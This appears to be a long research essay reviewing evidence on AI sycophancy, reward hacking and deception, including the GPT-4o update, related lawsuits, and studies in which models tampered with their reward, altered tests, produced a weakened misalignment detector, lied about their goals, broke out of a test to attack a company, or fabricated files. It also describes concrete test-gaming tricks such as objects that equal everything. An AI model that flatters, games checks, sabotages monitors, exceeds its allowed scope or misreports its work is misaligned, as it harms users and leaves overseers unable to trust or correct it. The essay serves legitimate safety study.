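The judges were close to indifferent, but the last model flatters almost every time. The values of β are illustrative, and real training only approximates the ideal solution. If judges had instead chosen the correction 55% of the time, training at β = 20 would have cut agreement to less than half a percent.

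The effect is smaller when a model rarely agrees with the false claim before training. If it did so only 1% of the time, β = 10 would raise that to 7%, compared with 65% in the table. Even when judges prefer agreement in most kinds of comparison, training may not reward it, because the reward depends on how strongly judges prefer each answer. Suppose they prefer agreement 55% of the time in nine kinds of comparison but only 5% of the time in a tenth, where the flattery is grotesque. The average gap is then about −0.11, so the reward favours correction.

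Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with the user or to responses that correct them. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chat model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made flattery more common on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher and rarer on the rest, as the theory predicts.

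### Do people really prefer flattery?

In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a judge preferred. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and judges also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers selected more strongly for answers that scored well on the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

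An answer can match the user's views because the user is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded whether agreement was appropriate as well as whether it occurred. In all three datasets of human choices it examined, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The gap, as a share of answer pairs, was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on judges from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user's claim was valid.

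These results weaken the idea that judges simply like flattery, but they don't rule out the mechanism. Excluding ties, judges chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The table shows how much training can magnify margins of that size. The effect depends on whether a reward model learns to reward agreement with correct claims or agreement in general, which could vary with who judges the answers. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

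AI judges, like human ones, can lead models to flatter users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also had an AI judge turn values such as empathy and social harmony into marking criteria. They trained one copy of a small model with criteria that emphasised a value and another with criteria that suppressed it. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher in the copy trained to emphasise the value. However, the team had searched for values likely to have this effect. Emphasising randomly chosen values raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others, so the result doesn't establish how often AI judges cause flattery.

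The largest effect came after training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Earlier conversation that revealed a persona also raised it, even when the persona belonged to someone else. A company can add such a profile to a chatbot without retraining the model, so some of the sycophancy users see comes from the product built around the model. A regulator would have to examine both the training and the finished product to find this sycophancy and correctly identify its source.

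### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within about five days of releasing it. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

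Thumbs-up ratings may be especially prone to this problem. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, since that person is more likely to share the mistake in it. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own prompts. OpenAI's explanation is plausible and comes from the people with the best access to the evidence. But the company called it an early assessment, and neither account includes the results of retraining the model without the new signal, which would be stronger evidence.

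The tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and separate frontier-risk checks covered abilities such as helping with a bioweapon. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The new model did well on standard behaviour tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Their approval was poor evidence that the model was sound, because its fault was winning approval through flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it, a decision it later described as wrong.

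The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to treating behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to stop a launch.

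OpenAI's release process thus separated severe risks from ordinary behaviour, and this separation affected the outcome. A model could pass every frontier-risk check and still urge people to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

Developers could also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and they prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. Applying the penalty requires an automatic detector of agreement, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty also applies only to agreement, so there is no reason to expect it to stop a coding agent from claiming to have read files it never opened.

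### What flattery does to users

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 models endorsed users' actions. On general requests for advice, the models did so 47% more often than human advisers. The paper also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the community had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. A Reddit verdict is a rough standard of right and wrong, but differences in taste alone can't easily explain a disagreement this large.

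Two experiments with 1,604 people then tested the effects. In the more realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some got a version that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and others got a less flattering one. On a seven-point scale, the flattered participants rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The study measured intentions rather than later behaviour, and the conflicts were deliberately minor, but it is still strong evidence that flattery affects people in general and not only those who are already unwell.

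More serious cases led 42 state attorneys general to write to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, on 10 December 2025. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists deaths that the letter connects with chatbots, including the suicides of two teenagers and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. According to Inside Investigator, the letter describes a sycophantic output as one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", especially through flattery or agreement, or by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The second quotation repeats OpenAI's description of the GPT-4o update almost word for word.

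The law firm Fox Rothschild notes that the definition also covers tailoring responses to exploit human evaluators, which describes reward hacking. Officials concerned with consumers and children had therefore defined the everyday harm partly by how training produces it.

The attorneys general also made demands that resemble those of frontier-safety laws. They asked for safety tests, procedures for recalling a harmful model, named executives to take responsibility for the problem, audits that state and federal regulators could review, and access for outside researchers before release. They also wanted a permanent warning on the screen where users type. The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to changes. The letter was not binding, but the attorneys general cited laws that could compel the companies to act, including those on defective products, failure to warn, unfair business practices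 and unlicensed mental-health advice.

Families and former users are testing some of those laws in court. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. Tech Justice Law, an organisation that brings such cases, says in its *Case Update* that these cases arose from GPT-4o. They were still pending in May 2026, so the claims about causation remained allegations.

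The Connecticut deaths have led to two lawsuits. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoia and helped direct it at her, according to Fortune (2025). The estate also alleges that the chatbot agreed that people were trying to kill him and invented technical details of the surveillance he feared. Soelberg's estate filed a federal suit over his suicide, and in April 2026 a judge refused to pause it while the state case continued, according to the Daily Journal (2026). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

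Other plaintiffs allege harm to people who never used the chatbot. A woman sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions about her. The court temporarily ordered the company to keep his account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a plan to murder him. If that is accurate, the conversation contained two failures, sycophancy followed by a weak refusal. Raine v. OpenAI, over a sixteen-year-old's suicide, concerns refusals more directly. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, one of them over the death of a fifteen-year-old.

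### From flattery to tampering

In all these cases the model said harmful things to one person at a time. Catastrophic risk laws cover different conduct, such as evading a developer's control. The best-known attempt to connect the two is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in June 2024. They trained a model on a sequence of tasks, each with a flaw that it could exploit for reward. At first it earned reward by matching a user's political views, and then by flattery in tasks that involved tools. Later it could score well by altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. The researchers did not train the model on the last task, but only observed what it did when it had access to the code that calculated its reward.

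The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those trials it also changed the tests that might have exposed the edit. A control model, trained to be helpful but without the sequence of flawed tasks, never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference. Training on the flawed tasks had taught the first model something that carried over to a more serious kind of cheating.

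It is much less certain that flattery was the important part of that sequence. By the time the model reached the last task, it had also been rewarded for falsifying checklists, which is much closer to rewriting a reward than agreeing with someone about politics is. The control model had skipped the whole sequence, so comparing the two models can't separate the effect of flattery from that of falsifying checklists.

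In a more direct test, the team retrained the model to stop exploiting the early tasks, and tampering became less common but did not disappear. This is some evidence that the two behaviours are connected, since changing the milder one changed the more serious one. But a developer who saw the flattery vanish might wrongly conclude that the tampering had gone too. Adding ordinary harmlessness training to the flawed tasks didn't prevent the tampering either.

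Later work has given more support to the second half of this progression than to the first. An appendix to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to reward hack with one that had not. A measure of oversight sabotage rose in the version that reward hacked and fell in the other. Because the comparison started from reward hacking rather than flattery, it did not test the first half. To do that, researchers could reward a current model only for flattery, then test whether it tampered more than a model trained equally intensely on harmless tasks.

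### Agreement and praise inside the model

Evidence also suggests that sycophancy is too varied to have one set of consequences. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates agreeing with a false claim from lavishly praising the user, and compares both with agreeing when the user is right. The study used questions that the model could answer correctly without a suggested answer, so ignorance couldn't explain its mistakes.

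For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the model's activations over examples that showed it and subtracted the average over examples that did not. This gave them a direction in the space of possible activations, which they added to or subtracted from the model's activations as it ran. If agreement and praise depended on a single mechanism, changing one would change the other.

The three behaviours turned out to be largely independent. In Qwen3-30B, a Chinese open-weight model, pushing along the direction for false agreement changed how often the model agreed with false claims by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the network's layers. Neither of the other two behaviours changed by more than about 1 point. The behaviours were less independent in Llama-3.1-8B, where changing praise by 38.8 points also changed another behaviour by 7.9 points.

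False and honest agreement can look identical in text, but the model's later layers also represent them differently. Their directions in the model's activations were almost the same in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated), but the similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25. A single overactive tendency to agree would not produce that pattern. The activations differ between going along with an error and accepting a truth, which makes false agreement look less like confusion. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how it relates to deception.

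The researchers have better evidence for agreement than for praise. They confirmed the separation on more natural conversations, but those mainly tested agreement, and they created the examples of praise by adding compliments to answers. They also looked only for linear directions, so they could have missed a more complicated shared mechanism.

Even agreement may not be a single behaviour in every model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared the internal directions for two behaviours: giving in on a fact, and abandoning neutrality to endorse a user's opinion. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and pushing along either one changed both behaviours. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11, and each direction was much more effective at changing its own behaviour. Using two separate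 directions in Llama cut sycophancy about opinions to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction.

These results make a general path from flattery to sabotage less likely. If suppressing false agreement doesn't change how much a model praises users, there is little reason to assume it would affect something as remote as reward tampering. But a training reward for pleasing people could still strengthen several separate mechanisms at once. Interventions that treat sycophancy as one trait, as work on "persona vectors" does, can also shift several kinds together, because a direction averaged over mixed examples overlaps with each of them. Since the mechanisms are separate, a low score on one kind of sycophancy is weak evidence of a low score on the others.

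### Flattering people who make large decisions

Flattery could also contribute to a disaster if the person being flattered is responsible for something dangerous, even if it never develops into something worse, such as an attempt to escape human control. Suppose a safety team writes an argument that a new model is ready for release and asks an existing model to find the flaws in it. Sharma and colleagues found that AI assistants in 2023 gave more favourable feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and less favourable feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. The same bias in a safety review would weaken the criticism the team needed.

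An official who asks for advice during a military or public-health crisis could face a similar problem. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or to consider that person's point of view. The same omission could be dangerous in a confrontation between states. But the study's participants were discussing minor personal disputes alone with a chatbot, while officials usually have colleagues, rival agencies and other sources of information. Those would protect against a flattering adviser unless the colleagues were consulting the same model and it was repeating their own views to them.

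Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people don't consistently want less flattery when more is at stake. As the stakes rose from low to high, the preference for agreeable answers fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in the Anthropic dataset but rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena. A consistent drop might have taught reward models to be stricter in serious cases. Their finding about user profiles is also relevant, since an assistant that knows an official's history and opinions has more to agree with.

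The case for this route to catastrophe is therefore an extrapolation from ordinary users, but researchers could test it fairly cheaply. They could give experienced reviewers safety reports with planted flaws, let them consult a model, and vary only whether the model is given the reviewer's preferred verdict. If reviewers missed more flaws when it was, then flattery, which consumer regulators already pursue, would also be weakening the checks on frontier models.

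## Does a model that cheats on its tasks go on to sabotage?

Researchers have tested whether cheating leads to sabotage more directly than they have tested whether flattery does. The model in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* had learned to falsify checklists before it rewrote its own reward, and later experiments start from that kind of cheating and leave out flattery. Cheating usually causes everyday harms, such as a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. If learning to cheat also makes a model undermine its overseers, complaints about such programs are evidence about catastrophic risk.

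### When a score and its aim come apart

A formal definition of reward hacking uses two quantities, the result a developer wants (U) and the score the developer can compute (R). On a programming task, U might be 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't, while R is 1 if the program passes a set of automatic tests and 0 if it doesn't. R and U nearly always agree for the programs people ordinarily write, so developers use tests as a score. But training pushes the model toward whatever behaviour makes the average of R highest, which can include writing programs that no ordinary programmer would write. The score is hackable if some change in the model's behaviour raises the average of R and lowers the average of U.

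Suppose a shop's software adds up orders incorrectly, and a test checks whether the total for a sample order equals 108. An honest fix would correct the addition. But the programming language Python lets a program define what "equals" means for new kinds of object, so a model can instead create an object that counts as equal to everything and return it in place of the total. The test then passes, although the software still adds up orders incorrectly.

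This trick is one of three hacks in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Another ends the program before the tests can fail, returning the code that signals success. The third alters the test report to show a pass.

Training is more likely to reinforce hacks on hard tasks, because honest solutions are rarer there. If a model hacks in a fraction h of its attempts and solves the problem honestly in a fraction s, hacks make up h/(h + s) of the rewarded attempts. If h is 0.1% and s is 50%, as on an easy problem, about 1 rewarded attempt in 500 is a hack, so training mostly strengthens honest work. On a very hard problem with the same h but s at 0.01%, 91% of rewarded attempts are hacks. A model that learns to hack on the hard problem can then do the same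 on the easy one. If it hacked every time, its average score there would rise from about 50% to 100%, while the share of working programs would fall from 50% to zero. These numbers are illustrative, but Golechha and colleagues got more consistent hacking after they switched to problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the time.

A model can cheat by repeating tricks that worked before. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a more general tendency, in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The difference matters because a reward-seeking model could invent new ways to cheat in situations unlike its training.

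### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

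OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The spread suggests that developers can build a capable model that doesn't cheat often.

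Gray Swan classes reward hacking under loss of control, one of its four catastrophic risk areas, even though the tasks are ordinary. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the inference that low-stakes cheating is a sign of worse problems when more is at stake. That inference would justify Gray Swan's classification, but the rates of reward hacking alone can't support it, because they measure only the cheating.

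Models also cheat when the rules are explicit. In 2026 AISI searched records of its cybersecurity tests on five models for actions that went outside the permitted scope or broke a stated rule. No prompt had asked the models to cheat, but all five did, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns in its reasoning about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, so ignorance of the rules can't explain those cases. AISI's automatic monitor may have missed some cheating, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds.

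Agents that rarely cheat alone may cheat in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a new problem without any shared record. The cheating rate was 70% among those who had previously been shown a successful cheat, but only 32% among those whose earlier record had been blank. Cheating carried over to a new task without further training, but the new task tested only whether agents would cheat, not whether they would sabotage.

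Most cheating that users notice does little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An automatic classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 6.0% as reward hacking and 1.2% as test tampering, with some complaints in several categories. It rated about 79% of the incidents negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people don't complain about cheating they haven't noticed, so the collection is better evidence of what kinds of cheating occur than of how often they occur.

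The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described less visible cheating in a 2026 essay, based mostly on long, difficult projects with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On some types of very hard task with no straightforward automatic check, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. When building a cyberattack for research, for example, a model might simulate parts of the attack and present the result as a complete success. Its write-up could also mislead a second model reviewing the work.

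Greenblatt calls this behaviour "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it mainly to training on tasks that graders can't check well. Greenblatt does not claim that the models have coherent hostile goals or sabotage work deliberately, but worries that developers plan to give AI systems much of the work of making later systems safe, where a poor result that looks good could do as much damage as sabotage. The evidence comes largely from one person's unusually demanding use of the models, but it matches the false work reports that Smyth and colleagues measured.

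### Anthropic's experiment

A model that cheats to make its work look good would not obviously go on to weaken a safety tool. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat could lead to such sabotage. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning in programming environments where those methods worked. Anthropic had used these environments for its own products.

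The team either described the hacks to the model in the prompt or first trained it on synthetic documents that described them in the style of ordinary pretraining text. Golechha and colleagues report that the documents alone did not raise the model's score on tests of misalignment. The model began to misbehave once it had discovered during reinforcement learning that the hacks earned reward.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model then lied about its goals. When a user asked about them, it reasoned privately that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would lead to its shutdown, then told the user that it wanted to help people. When the researchers asked for help with code for their own safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. It also cooperated with imagined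 bad actors. The researchers had not trained it to do any of this.

The weakened tool is better evidence than the private reasoning. A model can write about hacking servers like a fictional villain because its training data contains many such villains, and what it writes may not affect what it does later. But an overseer who relied on the weakened tool would have missed misaligned behaviour, whatever the reason for the weakness. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) describes the misalignment in Anthropic's study as strong and consistent across all its evaluations, so the finding doesn't rest on one transcript.

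After ordinary safety training on human preferences, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming tasks, so testing it only as a chatbot would have revealed little wrong. Yudelson and Ivanov report that the measures that did work included more diverse safety training and preventing the hacks. However, developers can't count on prevention, because blocking every hack is technically difficult.

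### Permission to cheat

Anthropic's other remedy, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that hacking is allowed. The model can still cheat and earn the reward, but in Anthropic's experiment it became far less misaligned elsewhere. Prompts that strictly forbade hacking produced the most misalignment. According to The Decoder, Anthropic uses inoculation in training Claude as a backstop against hacks it fails to detect.

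Models that are given permission to cheat are less likely to go on to sabotage, which suggests that practice at cheating is not enough to cause sabotage and that the link depends on what the model infers about itself from cheating. Golechha and colleagues describe this as a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". Unlike permitted cheating, cheating against a clear prohibition gives the model evidence that it is the kind of assistant that defies people, and it may act accordingly in other settings.

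On this account, inoculation can keep cheating from leading to sabotage while leaving the everyday harm in place. In the AISI study, models learned to hack fastest when the prompt encouraged it. Greenblatt likewise finds that inoculation and similar techniques have not stopped Claude from overselling and cheating. A developer could make real progress on sabotage, the more dangerous problem, and still give customers programs that only appear to work.

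Inoculation may also hide misalignment instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can leave a model with emergent misalignment that appears only when something in the context triggers it. An inoculated model might learn to behave badly only when its prompt resembles the one used in training. Tests without such prompts would then make inoculation look more effective than it is.

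### Attempts to reproduce the result

Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, all models whose weights anyone can download. They wrote about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the three hacks and trained the models on them. They then briefly trained the Olmo models to follow instructions, before training all four models by reinforcement learning on hackable programming problems. A successful hack earned the same reward as a working program.

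Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did unless the prompt also described the hacks. The misalignment that followed was uneven:

| Olmo model and run | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Overall misalignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

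Most of the increase in the overall score across the two models came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague. The 7B model's first run had the highest rate, but a comparison model trained the same way without hackable problems also drifted towards misalignment, so the increase due to hacking was less certain than in the 32B model. The study used a stricter judge than Anthropic's, so the two sets of rates are hard to compare directly.

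Inoculation did not have the effect Anthropic had found. The rates for framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor were highest under prompts that permitted or requested hacking. A reader commenting on the post by Golechha and colleagues pointed out the apparent conflict, but added that the rates were mostly low and the margins of error fairly wide. The study used only one model for this comparison, so it does not settle whether inoculation works.

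Golechha and colleagues also varied a penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour. With a higher penalty, models showed less misalignment and more often wrote out an honest attempt at the problem before cheating anyway. Golechha and colleagues suggest that misalignment may be lower because a model that never reasons about its cheating has merely memorised the trick. The difference may also be smaller than it appears, since misalignment is harder to detect in a model that conceals its reasoning.

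Yudelson and Ivanov got a more negative result. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a wider range of hackable tasks without telling them about any hacks, and both models found hacks themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The cheating carried over to new settings, including a chess test. But both models scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests of misalignment, apart from a fault that Kimi had shown before training.

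Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to worsen the result by adding a prompt that condemned reward hacking as a clear sign of misalignment. The models briefly hacked less, then resumed, and their scores on the misalignment tests barely changed. They never mentioned the prompt in the transcripts. This is some evidence against the self-image account, unless a prohibition matters only when the model pays attention to it.

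Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that their models had learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward or a bad character. The models often tried one exploit and gave up, even when a little exploration would have found another. The negative result is limited because almost all the tasks involved software and, as Yudelson and Ivanov say, the training may have been too weak. Both models did develop emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on written examples of bad behaviour.

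EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* supports the distinction between knowing how to use exploits and tending to use them. EleutherAI fine-tuned two models on examples of exploits, then tested them on 13 new types. When prompted to look for exploits, both models found about 35%. Without the prompt, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. Two models with similar ability to cheat could therefore present very different risks.

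Other studies found that mild cheating can lead to more serious cheating. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on simple conversations, many unrelated to computers, in which an assistant gamed the scoring. Yudelson and Ivanov report that the models went on to cheat on unfamiliar tasks and in more flagrant ways, but that only some became misaligned in other ways. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on low-harm hacks similarly led to hacks that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. It warns that models may have behaved differently because they recognised a test.

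OpenAI's results fall between those of Anthropic and of Yudelson and Ivanov. In an appendix, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports more deception as well as more oversight sabotage after reward hacking on real coding tasks. But the model did not become broadly misaligned, which the paper defines as showing malicious intent towards humans or promoting illegal or unethical acts. A model can therefore become more likely to undermine oversight without becoming generally hostile, and a test only for hostility could miss the change.

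### Did the experiments teach the models to cheat?

One objection to Anthropic's result is that the researchers supplied the hacks. A model may learn from documents about reward hacking that cheating is typical of bad AI systems, as well as how to cheat. Reinforcement learning might then only bring out a character that the documents had already described. Anthropic's finding that the documents alone caused no misalignment partly answers this objection. The standard set of documents also neither stressed nor played down a link between reward hacking and misalignment.

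The AISI study weakens that answer. Training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, raised misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, earlier preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, found that documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, without demonstrating it, could increase or decrease the hacking.

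Golechha and colleagues defend the design as realistic because text about reward hacking could easily enter a model's pretraining data, and may already have. That is a good reason to expect future models to know about hacks, but it doesn't show that they will react to the knowledge as Anthropic's model did. Yudelson and Ivanov add that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to discover hacks without documents or prompts. The setup made a rare event common enough to study, so its results are better evidence of what happens after a model learns to hack than of how often models learn to hack.

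The link may also look stronger than it is because failed experiments go unpublished. A commenter on *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* knew of several private attempts to cause broad misalignment by teaching models to hack, all of which had failed. Another commenter quoted an OpenAI study of a model that often reasoned about how its work would be graded. The study found no sign of a malicious persona when the model misbehaved.

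Anthropic returned to the question in August 2026 by deliberately training a misaligned, reward-seeking model, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*. According to InternetUA, the study found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. Because Anthropic set out to produce such a model, the experiment is evidence that cheating can lead to more serious misconduct, but not that ordinary training produces this progression.

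Researchers could settle much of the dispute by training four copies of one model, with or without the documents and with or without hackable tasks. If misalignment rose only in the copy trained on both, cheating would lead to broader misalignment mainly when the model had learned to associate it with worse behavior. For now, there is strong evidence that learning to cheat leads to more cheating, but the evidence that it leads to general misalignment is mixed and varies with the model and the text it was trained on.

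### When the cheating is itself the attack

A model's cheating can become dangerous even if the model never develops malice. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. InternetUA reports that the agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Like a model that fakes a test result, they were trying to do well on a task without doing it as intended, but they had the skill and access to attack a real company.

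*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes AISI's tests for similar conduct before OpenAI released the model. AISI asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation. The model went beyond the permitted targets and attacked the supply chain (the software and services that others rely on) more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. Another AI system simulated all the results of what the model did, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such actions, so the rates don't predict what would happen in real use. But they suggest that newer models don't always cheat less where cheating is most harmful.

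More capable models may also find ways to cheat that are harder to detect, as AISI warned after studying five models. The same habit can lead a model to sabotage oversight. If a monitor blocks the quickest way to finish a task, a model that has learned to take shortcuts may disable the monitor, even if it has no goal of escaping human control.

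## Is misleading a user the same failure as misleading a developer?

An agent that disables a monitor to finish a task becomes more dangerous if it then hides what it did. Frontier-safety laws treat such concealment as a reportable incident only when a model deceives its own developer and the episode shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. When a chatbot misleads a customer, consumer-protection law applies instead. If the two behaviours share a cause, training a model to be honest with customers should also make it more honest with its developer about its own conduct.

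People use the word "deception" for at least four behaviours that need separate tests: honest error, confident invention, lying under pressure, and concealment in pursuit of a goal.

### Four behaviours called deception

The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. If a model learned a wrong figure in training, say 15%, and gives it every time it is asked, it has made an honest error. Researchers recognise such errors by asking the question several times with nothing at stake and checking whether the answers are consistent but wrong. A wrong statistic usually does little harm, but a wrong drug dose could kill a patient, and an agent that mistakes a real power station for a simulation could cause a disaster.

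A model may also have no settled figure for the poverty rate, answering 9% one time and 14% another with equal confidence. Repeating the question exposes this invention because the answers vary. Whether it counts as deception depends on whether the model represents that it doesn't know the rate. If it does, its confident tone misleads the user about that, even though it has no belief about the rate itself to contradict. With agents, researchers can also check the log. The agents that fabricated a missing file in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* had already seen their tool fail, so they had evidence that the contents were made up. An invented reference might waste a student's afternoon, while an invented result in a safety report could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

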